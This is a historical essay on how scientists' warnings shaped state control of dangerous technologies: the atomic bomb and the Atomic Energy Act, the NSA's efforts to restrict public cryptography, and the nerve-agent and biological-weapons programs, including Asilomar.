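Physicists struggled to persuade Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the US government's wartime research and disliked advice that did not come through official channels. When a scientist in England pressed Conant about fission, Conant ended the conversation and, by his own account, forgot it. Bush told Lawrence that "I was running the show" and that Lawrence could work through the committee system or stay outside it. Palladium's account treats the two men fairly, pointing out that, like investors, they faced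 a flood of proposals from people who all claimed their ideas were vital to the war, and that they could not run a large organization if anyone with a good story could go around it.

Bush had meanwhile asked the National Academy of Sciences for its own assessment. *Report of the Uranium Committee*, by the academy's reviewers under the physicist Arthur Compton, warned that the country "must not risk giving an enemy nation the advantage" of being first. Conant, who had wanted to shelve uranium work until the war ended, changed his mind in September 1941. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014), he said, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first."

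Conant received the official copy of the MAUD report on October 3, and Bush met with the president six days later. Roosevelt agreed to expand the work, pay for it from a special source and exchange information fully with Britain. He restricted policy decisions to himself, the vice president, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff, Bush and Conant. None of the physicists who had raised the alarm were included. On November 6 the National Academy of Sciences (1941) added that such bombs might determine military superiority within a few years. Officials announced the reorganization just before the attack on Pearl Harbor, so the decision to push ahead came before the United States was at war.

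Einstein had told Roosevelt that a bomb was conceivable, while the MAUD Committee told Bush what it would cost and when it would be ready. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that Bush, Conant and the president all respected the committee's members. The danger from Germany was much the same in both warnings, and if anything had become more pressing. The main change was that a trusted body now said the weapon would work in time.

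### Moscow and the missing papers

Soviet physicists also wrote to their government, at first with as little effect as Szilard had in London. In February 1941 Maslov, a young physicist in Kharkov, appealed to the defense commissar to organize military work on atomic energy, and asked to work with the country's best engineers and chemists. He and a colleague had already proposed using uranium as an explosive and a poison. The Radium Institute (1941) reviewed their ideas on the military's behalf and answered that practical use was "a more or less distant prospect".

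A year later Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as an officer in the Red Army, noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin asking for Soviet research to resume and for work on a bomb to begin. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* tells the story and adds that the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943.

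Flerov's inference is an example of the attention hazard, since Breit's committee had revealed to an ally's physicist what it wanted to hide from an enemy. It is unclear how much his letter influenced Stalin. Soviet spies had been reporting on British and American work since 1941, and Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* credits those reports with leading the Kremlin to turn to its own physicists. Igor Kurchatov took charge of a program that, by Ord's count, had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. The Soviet government made the bomb a top priority only in August 1945, after Hiroshima.

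### What became of the people who warned

The US Army took over the American project in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. He divided the work into compartments, so that each scientist learned little beyond what his own task required. Szilard, by then at the project's Chicago laboratory, thought this slowed the science and often complained about it. That October Groves drafted a letter asking the attorney general to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, refused to sign it, and Groves had Szilard followed instead.

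The secrecy Szilard had asked for in 1939 now limited what he could learn and whom he could tell. Scientists who wanted to discuss how the bomb would affect the postwar world had no approved way to do so with other laboratories, let alone the public.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had far better access to leaders but was no more successful. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and came to believe that Britain and the United States should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, as a first step toward controlling it together. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944, but Churchill was hostile to any approach to the Russians, and the meeting went badly. Roosevelt was friendly when they met in August and gave Bohr the impression that he agreed. In September, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a short secret agreement to keep the project secret and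 continue cooperating on it after the war. They also ordered inquiries into Bohr to make sure that he passed nothing to the Russians. Churchill wrote to his scientific adviser that Bohr perhaps ought to be confined.

Churchill understood nuclear energy better than most politicians. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb* says that he had warned millions of newspaper readers about it a few weeks before Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission. Bohr did not need to convince him that the weapon would be terrible, but they disagreed about whether to keep a temporary lead or trade it away.

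In April 1945, Groves argued in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that if the United States continued to lead in atomic weapons, "its future will be much safer" and peace more likely. A month later, Szilard tried to reach President Truman, who sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan, predicted an arms race and proposed that scientists advise the cabinet directly. Byrnes recalled that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" had made an unfavorable impression.

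In June James Franck's committee of Chicago scientists, which included Szilard, answered Groves's argument without having seen it. They wrote that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because the basic science was widely known. They also argued that an unannounced attack would destroy the trust that international control required, so they proposed showing the bomb to the world's representatives in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of four senior project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. This was a serious objection. It shows that the physicists disagreed, and it gave officials expert support for their existing plans.

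Szilard then drafted a petition to Truman, which about seventy scientists signed. Its central demand was that the United States should not use atomic bombs unless it had published its surrender terms "in detail" (Glaser, 2025, *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*). The signatories sent it through Army channels, and Truman probably never saw it.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

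Wartime secrecy had rested on emergency powers, so when the war ended, Congress had to decide who would own atomic energy. In October 1945 the War Department had a bill ready, known as the May–Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers sit on the governing commission and imposed heavy penalties for security breaches. Scientists from the wartime laboratories organized against it, giving interviews, writing articles and visiting members of Congress. Szilard was among the most active. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge.

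A section of McMahon's first draft, "Dissemination of Information", would have left basic science free. In February 1946 the public learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic secrets. Congress rewrote the section as "Control of Information" and added a committee through which the military could follow and contest the commission's work. Truman signed the act on August 1.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, which took over the Army's laboratories and factories at the start of 1947. The state monopoly was nearly complete. The commission owned all material that could fuel a bomb or a reactor, and nearly all the plants that could make it. Nobody could hold a patent on an atomic weapon. Private companies could not build their own power reactors until Congress loosened the law in 1954.

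The same act created a category called restricted data, which is secret from the moment it exists. It covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing their material, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication would do no harm. Anyone who passed restricted data to others intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

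Palladium describes the result as civilian control but not control by scientists. Groves was angry enough to suspect Szilard of having written the act. The scientists had succeeded in keeping officers from running the laboratories, but they had fought over which part of the government would hold the monopoly, and the commission went on making bombs. The act also ended most exchange of atomic information with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had done much to start the American project. In January 1947, the British government decided to build its own bomb.

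### Why international control failed

Bush was one of many people inside the government who wanted an international system. In September 1945 he told Truman that the choice was between a secret arms race and collaboration. He doubted that sharing science gave much away, because the United States could not hide it from Russia without also hiding it from most American scientists. He answered the objection that the country would lose its bargaining power by saying that "there is no powder in the gun", since the United States could not really threaten to fire.

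In early 1946, US government advisers proposed that an international authority own uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, so that a country that seized one would reveal its intentions. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen to present the plan to the United Nations that June, added that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing ones before setting up controls.

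Under either order, one side would have been weaker during the transition and would have had to trust the other to finish, which neither had much reason to do. Stalin had a crash program under way and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. The United States was still making bombs and tested two of them in the Pacific in July, during the talks. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote in December, and the proposal was never adopted. Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August 1949.

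### What difference the warnings made

Grace investigated a popular story in which Szilard foresaw a catastrophe years ahead and did something useful about it. She credited him with his predictions and found that his secrecy campaign had probably slowed the German project, though that project fell far behind for other reasons too. She accepted that he and Einstein had alerted Roosevelt, but did not think the resulting committee had caused the later acceleration of the American bomb project.

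Wellerstein is more dismissive of the letter. He told Grace that without it, some other agency would have set up a similar committee, and the date of the bomb would hardly have changed. He thinks most serious historians would not find this very controversial, although he puts it more strongly than most do. In his view, Szilard's lasting contribution was the habit of secrecy, and the person who mattered most was Bush, who had the power to turn a small investigation into a production program.

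Both are persuasive that Einstein's letter made little difference, but other warnings may have mattered. The MAUD report, which did persuade Bush, grew out of a memorandum by Frisch and Peierls, two other refugees who feared a German bomb. This mostly shifts the credit from Einstein and Szilard to Frisch and Peierls, and leaves open whether governments would have pursued the bomb without any of them.

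Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, sees the episode as a race based on a mistake. The physicists called for a crash program because they believed Hitler was ahead, but Germany never made a comparable effort and decided against one in 1942. He suggests that without their advocacy the bomb might have arrived as much as a decade later, perhaps after Stalin's death, when agreement might have been easier. He advises experts to make sure a race is really happening, be wary of secrecy and hold on to their own power.

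The decade is a guess, as Belfield more or less admits. The physicists of 1940 could not have followed the first piece of advice, because Germany had an army project that included its best physicists, and nobody in Britain or America could foresee how small it would stay. Belfield thinks the physicists were arguably right to act on what they knew.

His argument is much stronger for the end of the war. In November 1944 an American scientific mission in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up, and he was the only scientist to leave for that reason. The Army continued the project. After Hiroshima its publicists emphasized the race with Germany, partly because it seemed to justify the project, as Wellerstein notes in his blog post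 *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015). Frisch and Peierls had recommended a bomb to deter a German one, but the governments that took their advice were not bound by that purpose, and the bomb was first used on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons.

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied the scientists' attempts to influence policy and concluded that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to leaders are not enough. In their view, anyone who wants to affect decisions reliably must be the one who makes them. Lerangis's Palladium article contrasts Szilard, who could get colleagues to sign petitions but had no organization behind him, with Bush, who knew how to make deals and left policy to the politicians.

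Bohr's experience supports them, since he failed despite having access that few scientists have ever had. Bush's experience fits less well, because he was as close to power as any technical person in the country and also failed to get international control. The scientists who beat the May–Johnson bill held no office, but they had public attention and a senator with his own bill. They were also asking Congress to choose among American institutions, which didn't require giving up any advantage over the Soviet Union.

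The physicists' requests seem to have mattered at least as much as their position. In 1941 they offered frightened governments a weapon, but in 1944 and 1945 Bohr, Franck and Szilard asked the same governments to limit a weapon they had nearly built. By then the scientists had also lost most of their leverage, because the Army had its factories and enough people willing to finish the bomb.

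## How did the United States try to control public cryptography?

The researchers who alarmed the NSA in the 1970s needed little more than paper, a computer and a journal that would publish their work, unlike the physicists who built the atomic bomb.

Until 1976, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which scrambled and unscrambled the text, and someone had to carry it safely from one to the other. Governments could pay for couriers and codebreakers, and hardly anyone else worked seriously on codes. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys, publishing one and keeping the other private. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the private key unlocks it, so strangers can write to each other in secret. The next year,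 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described a practical version called RSA, which is secure because it is very hard to work out which two large prime numbers were multiplied together to produce a given number. The NSA gathered intelligence by reading other governments' messages, and those governments could now find a strong system in a library.

In this case, the state sought control although the people doing the work had not called it dangerous. The alarm came mainly from the NSA. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), an internal agency history says the NSA regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, although they had used no secret material. The academics were worried about weak codes. Hellman told a Stanford lawyer in 1977 that business was coming to depend on computers, and that inadequate commercial cryptography posed "an internal national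 security threat".

### The argument over 56 bits

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, invited companies to submit a code to protect the government's unclassified computer data. IBM had one that grew out of work on cash machines for a London bank. The NSA gave IBM's Walter Tuchman a security clearance and worked on the code with him, according to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), an internal NSA history that the agency partly declassified in 2007. The code became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977.

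Each extra bit in a DES key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Stanford Magazine, citing declassified documents, reports that the NSA wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two settled on 56. That gave about 72 quadrillion possible keys, 256 times as many as with 48 bits and 1/256 as many as with 64.

Diffie and Hellman thought this was too few. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalled that when the bureau published its draft in March 1975, he estimated that a $650 million machine could find a key in a week. By the time he and Hellman published their paper in 1977, their estimate had fallen to $20 million and a day. Johnson puts the critics' figure at about $9 million. On either estimate, a large government could afford to break DES and a company spying on a competitor probably could not. Inman, the admiral who ran the NSA from 1977, later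 told Stanford Magazine that this was roughly the intention.

Academics had warned the government that its encryption standard was weak and asked it to strengthen the standard, but one government agency benefited from the weakness. The National Bureau of Standards (1976) held a workshop on how one might design a machine to break the encryption by trying every key. The bureau kept the 56-bit key and promised to review the standard every five years.

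Critics also suspected that the NSA had built a trap door into DES, a secret way of reading its messages. A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the agency had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key but had not tampered with the design. Nobody has found a trap door, and IBM later disclosed that the design resisted a method of attack that outsiders did not know about when DES was created. Inman declared in 1979 that it was "totally false" to say the NSA had intervened to weaken DES, but he did not mention the bargaining over the key.

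### A letter about weapons

US export controls treated code-making equipment and technical data about it as munitions. In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. He argued that publishing such papers could count as exporting weapons technology. The letter gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

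Inman, who took over the NSA at almost the same time, cited a Senate finding that Meyer had acted on his own. Johnson agrees, but adds that the agency had "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public" and that Meyer had already been promoting the export-law idea internally. Meyer's superiors had not approved the threat, but they had been considering the same legal argument.

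Stanford's lawyer concluded that Hellman and his students could legally publish. By Hellman's account, the lawyer also said that the university would defend them in court but could not pay their fines or go to jail for them. Two of the students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, had planned to present their own papers. After talking to their families, they let Hellman, who had a permanent post, speak for them in October while they stood on the stage, and the government did nothing in response.

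In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private researchers to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. It thought a more precise system of review, with proper safeguards, might be lawful. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the administration did not release this opinion, which became public only when a subcommittee published it in 1980. Meanwhile, researchers worried that the rules would be enforced against them. Inman testified that his own lawyers and the Defense Department's disagreed with the opinion.

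### Secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented a cipher device with the help of a federal research grant, and a university foundation applied for a patent. On April 21, 1978, he received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. If he discussed the device with anyone but federal agents, he risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. He was also supposed to name everyone he had sent his technical report to, though his department's secretary might have mailed it to anyone who asked. The university protested, newspapers took up the story, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June.

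Inman called the secrecy order on Davida's patent application a bureaucratic error by middle managers, since the material was already in print. He also said that secrecy would not have come up if Davida had published in a journal instead of seeking a patent. This made the law a strange way to protect a dangerous idea, because an inventor could avoid it by publishing.

Carl Nicolai and his partners received a secrecy order at about the same time for their voice scrambler, which would cost about $100 and work with telephones and citizens' band radios. Time reported that before the order, NSA officials had offered the inventors research contracts and then asked them to become consultants, and that they refused both times. This does not show that the agency sought the order because they had refused.

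The NSA's own experts disagreed about whether to classify the scrambler. A declassified NSA article, which a reader quotes in the comments on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), says that the research and communications-security staff were opposed. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, said that so many similar systems were public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The staff who intercepted foreign messages wanted the secrecy order, and Inman sided with them, choosing to "err on the side of national security". The Patent Office lifted the order that October and granted the patent in 1980.

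Inman told Congress that he had heard from Nicolai's lawyer and publicist on the same day. Buyers could now reason that if the NSA wanted to restrict the scrambler, it must be good. Johnson records that some of Inman's own staff at the NSA had feared this kind of attention hazard. They preferred to do nothing about public cryptography, because any public discussion might lead other countries, especially in the Third World, to buy better codes.

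After the two disputes, the agency required a board of its most senior employees to approve any request for a secrecy order on a patent application. By 1980 it had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

### Who would pay for the research

The National Science Foundation paid for much of the academic research that worried the NSA. In 1975 one of its grant holders, who also worked with the NSA, told a foundation official that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. Neither the foundation's lawyers nor the NSA's could find such a law.

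Two NSA officials raised the matter again in April 1977, suggesting that a presidential directive gave the agency control over all cryptographic work. Fred Weingarten of the NSF agreed to send them grant proposals for technical review. He refused secret reviews, which he described as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why". A few weeks later, one of the officials thanked the NSF for agreeing to consider the "security implications" of grants. Weingarten's superior, John Pasta, wrote to his managers that he had not agreed to this.

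Technical review did little to help the NSA foresee threats. The agency had approved the grant that Rivest used in developing RSA, and its historian complained that the proposal was so general that nobody had spotted the threat.

In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal, citing an "interagency matter". The next day Inman called to offer NSA money to fund the work. Adleman declined, fearing that the agency would classify his results and leave him with no way to object. Inman told *Science* that he had simply found a good proposal to start a research program with. But Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, says the NSA had told the NSF that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, so Adleman had good reason to be wary.

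The NSF funded him in December after all, on condition that he report any results that might need to be secret and hold them back for up to 60 days while the government decided. MIT objected to similar terms for Rivest and negotiated different ones.

### Inman's case and the voluntary review

Inman wanted authority similar to the government's power over restricted data, and he thought he needed a new law to get it. His staff drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison for those who disobeyed. Johnson calls the bill "dead on arrival". President Carter's administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's hold on commerce and research, and few people were ready to give the NSA more power over private communications, since Congress had recently learned that the agency and its predecessor had obtained copies of most international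 telegrams for thirty years.

So Inman tried persuasion, giving *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director in 1978 and making the first public speech by one in January 1979. He argued that open research could lead foreign governments to adopt codes the NSA could not break and might expose the methods that protected American messages. He accepted that private cryptography could benefit the public, and said the government should intervene only in the most difficult cases.

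At the University of California, Berkeley, hostile faculty members argued with the admiral for an hour. Then Michael Heyman, the vice chancellor, asked his colleagues what they would do if the admiral was telling the truth about the danger. The discussion that followed led to the Public Cryptography Study Group, which the American Council on Education set up in 1980. Its nine members included Davida, Hellman and the NSA's chief lawyer.

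The group considered making researchers submit their papers to the NSA but rejected the idea, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. It instead recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send their papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return each paper promptly and explain any proposed cuts as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of two people chosen by the NSA's director and three chosen by the president's science adviser, and could still publish afterward.

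Hellman voted for the plan. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge about actual code systems. He feared that voluntary review would be a first step toward compulsory review, and that the NSA could use the group's report to argue for tighter control.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and it had settled both cases with the authors. This was milder than Davida had feared, although the count leaves out any authors who avoided sensitive subjects or never submitted their work. Wallerstein points out that the system had unusual advantages. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, they published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject. The agency still worried that one "blockbuster" paper could get through and do serious damage. The review was voluntary, like the NSA's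 reported requests to AI companies in 2026, and lasted about a decade. Inman said it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

### From papers to products

By the 1990s the government was mostly trying to control software and equipment. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email with RSA. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors spent almost three years investigating whether he had broken the export rules, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile MIT's press had published the source code as a printed book, since the rules did not cover those. Anyone abroad could buy it and scan it.

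In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. The NSA had designed it to encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and give the halves to investigators who had legal authority to listen. Civil liberties groups and much of the industry objected, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that the U.S. government could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could bypass the feature that gave investigators access and still keep the strong encryption. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chips, and officials abandoned them within a few years.

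Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he would need a license, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech and that the government could not require a license to publish it. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The court then withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before they did, so Bernstein never got a final ruling on whether the old rules were constitutional. In 2000 a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

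Companies also pressed for this change, for commercial reasons. For much of the decade, they could easily get permission to export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. DES gave an attacker 65,536 times as many keys to try. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) describes the NSA and the FBI arguing publicly for limits while Microsoft and others wanted to sell their best security products abroad. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of it. In January 2000 the department let companies export mass-market products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. It also let people post public source code online if they notified the government.

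### Why control mostly failed

The controls usually came after publication. *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and about 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. Anyone could copy a code system from a magazine, whereas a bomb program needed tons of uranium and factories that officials could guard. Hellman doubted that even a law against publishing would have worked, because researchers would "give 100 talks" before submitting a paper.

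Other countries also had capable mathematicians. Johnson cites a 1994 study that counted 1,952 cryptography products in 33 countries. British government codebreakers discovered public-key methods a few years before the Americans and kept them secret until 1997, but academics still found the same ideas. In 2000, the US government chose a cipher by two Belgians to replace DES.

Commercial demand led parts of the government to support public cryptography. Carter divided responsibility for the field between the NSA and the Commerce Department, and they fought over it for the rest of his term. Later, the government needed secure payments for business to grow on the internet. The NSA also lost control of DES, the standard it had weakened. It proposed a stronger replacement in 1987, but banks had spent so much on DES equipment that they asked to keep it.

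The First Amendment probably mattered more as a legal risk to the government than as a settled rule, since no court gave a final answer in Bernstein's case and one federal judge had sided with the government in a similar dispute. But the Justice Department had recognized in 1978 that the government's legal position was weak, and each new attempt at control risked a court challenge that the government might lose. The researchers also had an advantage in public debate, because the NSA could rarely give evidence of the harm it predicted without revealing which codes it could break.

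### What the controls bought

The NSA did gain time, as DES remained the federal standard for more than two decades. In 1997, volunteers on the internet took five months to find a DES key. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found one in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Diffie wrote that the only remaining question was how cheaply people could extract DES keys, and he expected many to keep using DES because they had invested so much in it.

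Some companies preferred to sell a single version everywhere, so the export limits also weakened products inside the United States, where the law allowed any key length. The limits may have helped the NSA read foreign messages, though how much is hard to know. Inman told Stanford Magazine that foreigners adopted encryption more slowly than he had expected because for years almost nobody outside governments wanted it. Part of the delay would therefore have happened without controls.

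By 2014 Inman was more worried about foreign theft of American secrets, such as designs for the F-35 fighter, and said that in hindsight he would have asked how quickly researchers could make good protection available. Hellman still believed that most of what he had done was right, but admitted that during the dispute he had listened to his ego and never seriously asked whether the NSA had a point.

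In 2015, researchers found that many secure websites still accepted the short, weak keys that U.S. export rules had required in the 1990s, and that an attacker could make some browsers use them.

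## Did warnings about biology and poisons bring restraint or weapons?

Commercial demand helped free cryptography from state control. It protected research on poisons much less, because a substance too dangerous to sell to farmers could interest an army for that same reason.

### Pesticides too toxic for farms

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for new insecticides when he made tabun, the first nerve agent, on December 23, 1936. He hoped to help reduce world hunger, according to the Collaborative on Health and the Environment's *Gerhard Schrader*, but tabun was far too toxic to spray on crops. Lockwood, who wrote a history of insects as weapons, says that Schrader understood the military significance of his discovery and informed the Army Weapons Office in Berlin. A Nazi decree required inventors to report anything that might be useful in war.

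According to American Scientist's *Nerve Agents*, the German army took over the research, evaluated tabun and a related compound, sarin, as weapons, and began building factories. The sarin plant was unfinished when Soviet forces captured it. Germany stockpiled tabun but did not use it against the Allies.

Schrader's government had imposed the duty to report in order to find weapons, so a normally mild form of control led straight to appropriation.

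Something similar happened in democratic Britain after the war. In 1952 researchers at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) found a group of compounds that seemed to be powerful insecticides. ICI began selling one of them, amiton, in 1954 and withdrew it in 1958 because it was too toxic for agriculture, according to Discover's *VX Nerve Agent*. By then military scientists had noticed these compounds. American Scientist reports that the nerve agent VX came from an ICI laboratory and went to Porton Down, the British chemical weapons research center, after proving too toxic for farms.

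A government plant at Nancekuke, in Cornwall, also made amiton. When a member of the House of Lords asked why, the head of the chemical defense establishment replied that his organization assessed possible weapons to protect British forces against them, and that Nancekuke had the experience to handle such compounds (Hansard, 1994). That may well be true, but such research can also help to develop weapons. Britain gave up its chemical weapons in the 1950s but passed VX, a British discovery, to the United States, which manufactured it in quantity for its arsenal.

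In both cases, chemists found that a product was too dangerous for its civilian purpose and told a state that had a military use for it. Neither company was asking for limits on weapons.

### Germ warfare as a precaution

Frederick Banting, the Canadian who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering insulin, warned his government about germ warfare because he wanted it to prepare. A medical officer in the First World War, he urged Canadian and British officials in memoranda and meetings to get ready for chemical and biological attacks. Legion Magazine reports that he had a mixed reception when he led a mission to England in September 1939. Canadian universities had been doing a little research on germ weapons since 1937, with hardly any money. Today I Found Out's *Canada's Biological Warfare Program* says that Banting then raised half a million dollars from the distiller Samuel Bronfman and the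 department-store owner John David Eaton, and the research then expanded quickly.

Banting wanted offensive weapons as well as protection. Press for Conversion! (2002), a peace campaign's magazine, quotes a book that describes him as obsessed with the German threat and eager to attack the German population with bacteria. Banting died in 1941, but the work continued. A Books in Canada review of *Deadly Allies*, John Bryden's history of the program, says that late in the war Canada was ready to use plague against Japan if Japan used biological weapons first.

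In Washington, the government asked scientists for the warning. The Public Health Service and the Army Surgeon General's office were already concerned, according to a 1944 history by George Merck, the head of the wartime program (the University of Oxford has put extracts online). In October 1941 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess biological warfare, and the academy formed a committee under the bacteriologist E. B. Fred.

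The committee first considered the possibility that enemies might attack people, crops or livestock. In February 1942 it sent Stimson a report recommending a civilian agency to look into "defensive and offensive aspects", according to the National Academies' *Committees on Biological Warfare 1941-1948* (2001). A second report followed in June, and both found biological warfare feasible. In August the government created the War Research Service, with Merck, a pharmaceutical executive, as its director. In December a general orally ordered the Army's Chemical Warfare Service to take up the work, according to Merck's chronology at the University of Oxford. The Army opened its research center at Camp Detrick, Maryland, in 1943.

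An official history from inside the program says the committee's reports formed "the basis for all future planning" (the University of Oxford has transcribed the passage), which is better evidence of their influence than the order of events alone. But the scientists were answering officials who already suspected that the danger was real, so their reports probably did more to shape the American program than to start it.

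Once the committee had said that an enemy could use germs, studying defense and studying attack became hard to separate. A January 1946 news report, *Offensive-Defensive Study Of Disease Germs For Use In War* (Papers Past), described the results as defenses that could serve as offensive weapons if necessary. Vogel's dissertation on the program found that some of the country's most prominent microbiologists had organized the research and staffed Detrick. Many of the people who understood the danger went on to work on the weapon, as the physicists of 1940 had. As with the bomb, Germany had no comparable program, although Japan had one and used it in China.

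### Renunciation in Washington, expansion in Moscow

After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, the United States destroyed its stockpiles and converted its facilities. A week after the announcement, the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg asked Congress for international controls. In *Biological Warfare and the Extinction of Man* (Lederberg, 1969), he argued that the great powers had "very little to gain and much to lose" from such weapons, since they already deterred one another with nuclear arms.

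Lederberg took the argument to Geneva the following August. He told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1970) that molecular biology, the study of life at the level of genes and other molecules, could transform medicine but could also start a biological arms race. Generals still thought germ weapons unreliable, and he wanted governments to act before that changed and countries came to depend on such weapons.

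The early warning about biological weapons seems to be the kind that ought to work. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and keeping these weapons. But the two superpowers had removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*).

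At the end of 1971, just before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons program. The program used new genetic techniques to make germs more useful as weapons and eventually included 40 to 50 facilities, many of them belonging to a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The Soviet Union violated the treaty from the day it came into force in 1975.

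Warnings about laboratory accidents, by contrast, led scientists to postpone some experiments. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a young researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned the Stanford biologist Paul Berg and urged him not to put genes from a tumor virus into a bacterium that can live in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 researchers met at Asilomar, California, to decide how to resume the work safely.

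The participants agreed on safety rules that matched the precautions to the risk of each experiment. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these rules in 1976 and required laboratories to follow them as a condition of funding. The guidelines are still in force in the United States. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, says that participants accepted reform because they feared that the government would otherwise impose something harsher.

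The organizers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda, saying the new treaty had dealt with them. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), three Soviet scientists attended, hiding their links to their country's weapons program and pretending Soviet biology was far behind. Susan Wright, a historian of genetic engineering quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, argues that the organizers had to exclude military questions because the meeting was designed to support an existing decision to let the NIH develop voluntary controls.

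Asilomar is a good example of scientists getting restraint on one danger, laboratory accidents. They never tried to restrain an arms program, so it doesn't show that they could have.

### Did Western warnings reach the Soviet program?

The Berg letter and Asilomar cannot have caused the Soviet decision, because they came more than two years after it. The Soviet government already knew, without Berg's warning, that the new genetics might be dangerous.

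The best account of the Soviet decision is Zilinskas (2016), *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. It draws on his 2012 history with Leitenberg, which used interviews with former weapons scientists. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind after the government suppressed genetics for decades. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up and knew that military programs got it. He is said to have remarked, "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas thinks the quotation may be apocryphal.

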